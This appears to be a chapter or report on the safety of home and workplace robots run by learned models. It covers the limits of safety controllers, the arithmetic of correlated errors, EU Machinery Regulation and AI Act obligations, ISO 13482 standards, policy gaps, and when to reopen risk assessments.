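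Mantis Robotics (2026) sells an arm with built-in sensors that detect nearby objects, and the arm adjusts its speed automatically. The company says that SGS Fimko, a Finnish testing firm, has certified the arm, and that all its safety features reach level d. The arm can move at up to 10 metres per second with a payload of 5 kilograms, so the payload alone can have 250 joules of kinetic energy. Without a fence, people near the arm depend almost entirely on its safety features.

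A controller of this kind can enforce limits only on things it can measure reliably, such as speed, force, position and distance. It can't tell bleach from water, so if the model picks the wrong bottle, the robot can bring it slowly and gently to a thirsty child without breaking any of the controller's rules.

A second recognition program could check the bottle, but safety would still depend on a learned model. Suppose the first model picks a wrong bottle once in 1,000 fetches and the second misses one wrong bottle in 1,000. If their mistakes are independent, a wrong bottle gets through once in a million fetches, or once a day in a fleet that fetches a million bottles daily. If the second model instead misses half of the first one's mistakes, because both misread the same labels, a wrong bottle gets through 500 times a day. About 3,000 trials without an error could support each of the one-in-1,000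 figures, but multiplying them assumes that the mistakes are independent, which nobody has shown.

The controller can check where the gripper is reaching but not what is in the bottle, so it is safer to rely on location. The family can lock the bleach away and keep drinks on one shelf, and the controller can block the gripper from reaching anywhere else for a drink. This works as long as nobody puts bleach on that shelf.

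Stopping must also be safe, and it isn't when the robot is in mid-stride or holding a pan over a lit burner. A controller set too cautiously will stop the robot so often that its owner looks for a way to disable the controller.

### EU rules for learned safety components

The EU's Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027, corrected from 14 January, according to IBF Solutions. A European Parliament summary says the regulation requires an independent body to assess six categories of machinery. These include older concerns such as vehicle lifts, as well as safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning.

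It is debatable whether a model that stops learning before it goes on sale is "self-evolving". Cristal Standards (2025), a consultancy, argues that it is, because its behaviour was learned, regardless of when. This interpretation has no legal force. But a safety rule that excluded such models would make little sense, because a manufacturer could avoid the independent assessment by freezing its model and replacing it with a newly trained one every month. A cautious manufacturer would plan for such models to count as self-evolving.

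The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, was also due to apply in full to AI in machinery, but an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 changed this to avoid overlapping rules. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the Machinery Regulation is now the main framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine, so manufacturers should not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

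The European Commission must now add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Under the amendment text in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, these requirements must reflect the AI Act's main technical requirements and its articles on quality management, logs, post-sale monitoring and serious incident reporting. Until the Machinery Regulation has its own AI standards, manufacturers can show that they comply by using those written for the AI Act.

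For about a year and a half, the general safety requirements may apply without the detailed ones for AI. Existing standards may not fill the gap. According to the European Commission's *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026), by April 2026 the Commission had nearly finished reviewing about 670 machinery standards for use under the new regulation. It expected to add restrictions where they don't cover new requirements such as AI safety. A robot maker that relies on ISO 10218 should check whether the standard's listing carries such a restriction.

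The European Commission explains that AI in a product is high-risk under the AI Act if it is a safety component or the product itself, and if the product must undergo independent assessment. Safety components include those whose failure endangers people, which could describe a robot foundation model. But the Machinery Regulation makes independent assessment compulsory for learned systems that ensure safety functions. If an ordinary certified controller performs those functions and the model only chooses the movements, the robot may not need independent assessment, so the model may also escape the high-risk requirements. The model would then be the least scrutinized part of the robot, although it would be the source of the error with the bleach.

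The manufacturer itself would still have to assess that danger. Perlo and colleagues quote the regulation's rule that such a machine must not act "beyond its defined task and movement space". If a robot accepts any household request, its task will be difficult to define narrowly enough for this rule to have any effect.

### ISO 13482 and service robots

Home robots fall outside ISO 10218, so assessors turn to ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), which covers mobile servants, robots that physically assist people and robots that carry them. The 2014 edition is still current. Perlo and colleagues cite a 2025 edition, but the intended replacement, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was still a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026, almost a year after ISO registered it for the final vote.

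The new edition will also cover commercial service robots and include requirements for contact with people and more information on the reliability of safety functions, but an earlier ISO draft contains no requirements for transporting people, which the 2014 edition covers. ISO is also working on safety requirements common to industrial and service robots, but that draft also excludes lifting people. Designers of robots that help people out of bed may therefore find less guidance in the new standards than in the old one. ISO 25785-1, the planned standard for robots that balance actively, won't apply in homes.

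### Gaps in policy

Perlo and colleagues compared rules in the US, EU and UK and named several gaps that bear on physical safety.

The first is certification. Cars mostly stay on roads, but a general-purpose robot may enter homes, shops and schools, and no established process certifies it for all of them. Consumer laboratories that test materials and locks are poorly equipped to evaluate a robot's decisions, and it is often unclear which regulator is responsible. Perlo and colleagues propose compulsory certification before sale, with stricter tests where the risk is higher, and a document for each robot that states how its developers trained it and where it may operate.

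They also found few reliable tests of robot safety and no law requiring them. Researchers have since published many, including GuardianBench and SafeStage, so the main gaps now are legal requirements and agreed pass marks. Given the arithmetic above, if a law required only a high score on such a test, that score would provide little evidence about errors as rare as one in ten million.

Monitoring after sale is another gap. Perlo and colleagues want robots to carry a "black box" that stores sensor data, and if possible the model's reasoning, from the minutes before an accident. They acknowledge that these recordings would create a privacy risk in a home. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to keep data on safety-related decisions for a year, and the AI Act requires at least six months. A manufacturer can meet both requirements by keeping the data for a year, although Perlo and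 colleagues call them contradictory. It is less clear who should read the data, but the EU's planned rules on monitoring and incident reports may settle that for some robots by 2028.

The new rules do least to close the gap in liability. If a company installs another firm's new model on an old robot and the robot injures someone, the fault could lie with the robot's maker, the model's developer, the company that installed the update or the person who gave the instruction. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 offers a precedent by making a designated company answerable while a car drives itself. Without such a rule for home robots, each company has a reason to leave it to another to assess the robot and model together.

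### When to reopen an assessment

An assessment rests on assumptions about how often things go wrong, and an incident can show that one of them was false. Two months before the explosion at Illiopolis, someone used the emergency hose without authorisation. Nobody was hurt, but the incident showed that the rule on supervision wasn't working. A comparable event with a robot should lead to a review of the assessment, even if it caused no damage.

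For a home or workplace robot, the assessor should look again after any of these:

- The robot injures someone, or hits or clamps someone harder than the contact limits allow.
- A safety function fails, even with nobody nearby.
- The robot completes a triggering act that it should not have, such as lighting a burner or opening the medicine cupboard.
- A person or remote operator steps in at the last moment to prevent harm.
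- Someone bypasses a safeguard, or people do so regularly to get the work done.
- A robot with the same model makes a dangerous mistake somewhere else.

The last item matters because different robots can fail in the same way. If a robot serves someone drain cleaner, families in other cities should be told, even if their own robots have never touched it.

A new person in the home calls for a review before any incident occurs, as do new software and tools. Ferraro and colleagues report that ISO 10218-1 requires manufacturers to tell installers which tests to repeat after changing parts or adding hardware or software that can affect safety functions. Employers also have duties under ANSI/A3 R15.08-3, a US standard published in September 2026 that sets out users' responsibilities for the daily operation of industrial mobile robots, according to Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes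 Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026).

A single event can be strong evidence against a low error rate. Suppose a manufacturer claims that its robots make one serious error per ten million tasks, and a pilot group of 100 robots makes one within 25 days, after 500,000 tasks. If the claim were true, the chance of a serious error that early would be about 5%. The manufacturer might have been unlucky, but it should stop expanding the fleet until it knows the cause.

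Near misses give a warning sooner because there are more of them. If there were 50 for every serious error, a pilot fleet of 1,000 robots that met the claimed rate would have one serious error every 50 days and one near miss a day. Five near misses a day for a week would reveal a problem long before injuries did. The ratio of 50 is invented, and manufacturers would have to measure the real ratio for each kind of error. They would also have to record near misses on their own initiative, because the AI Act requires them to report only serious incidents.
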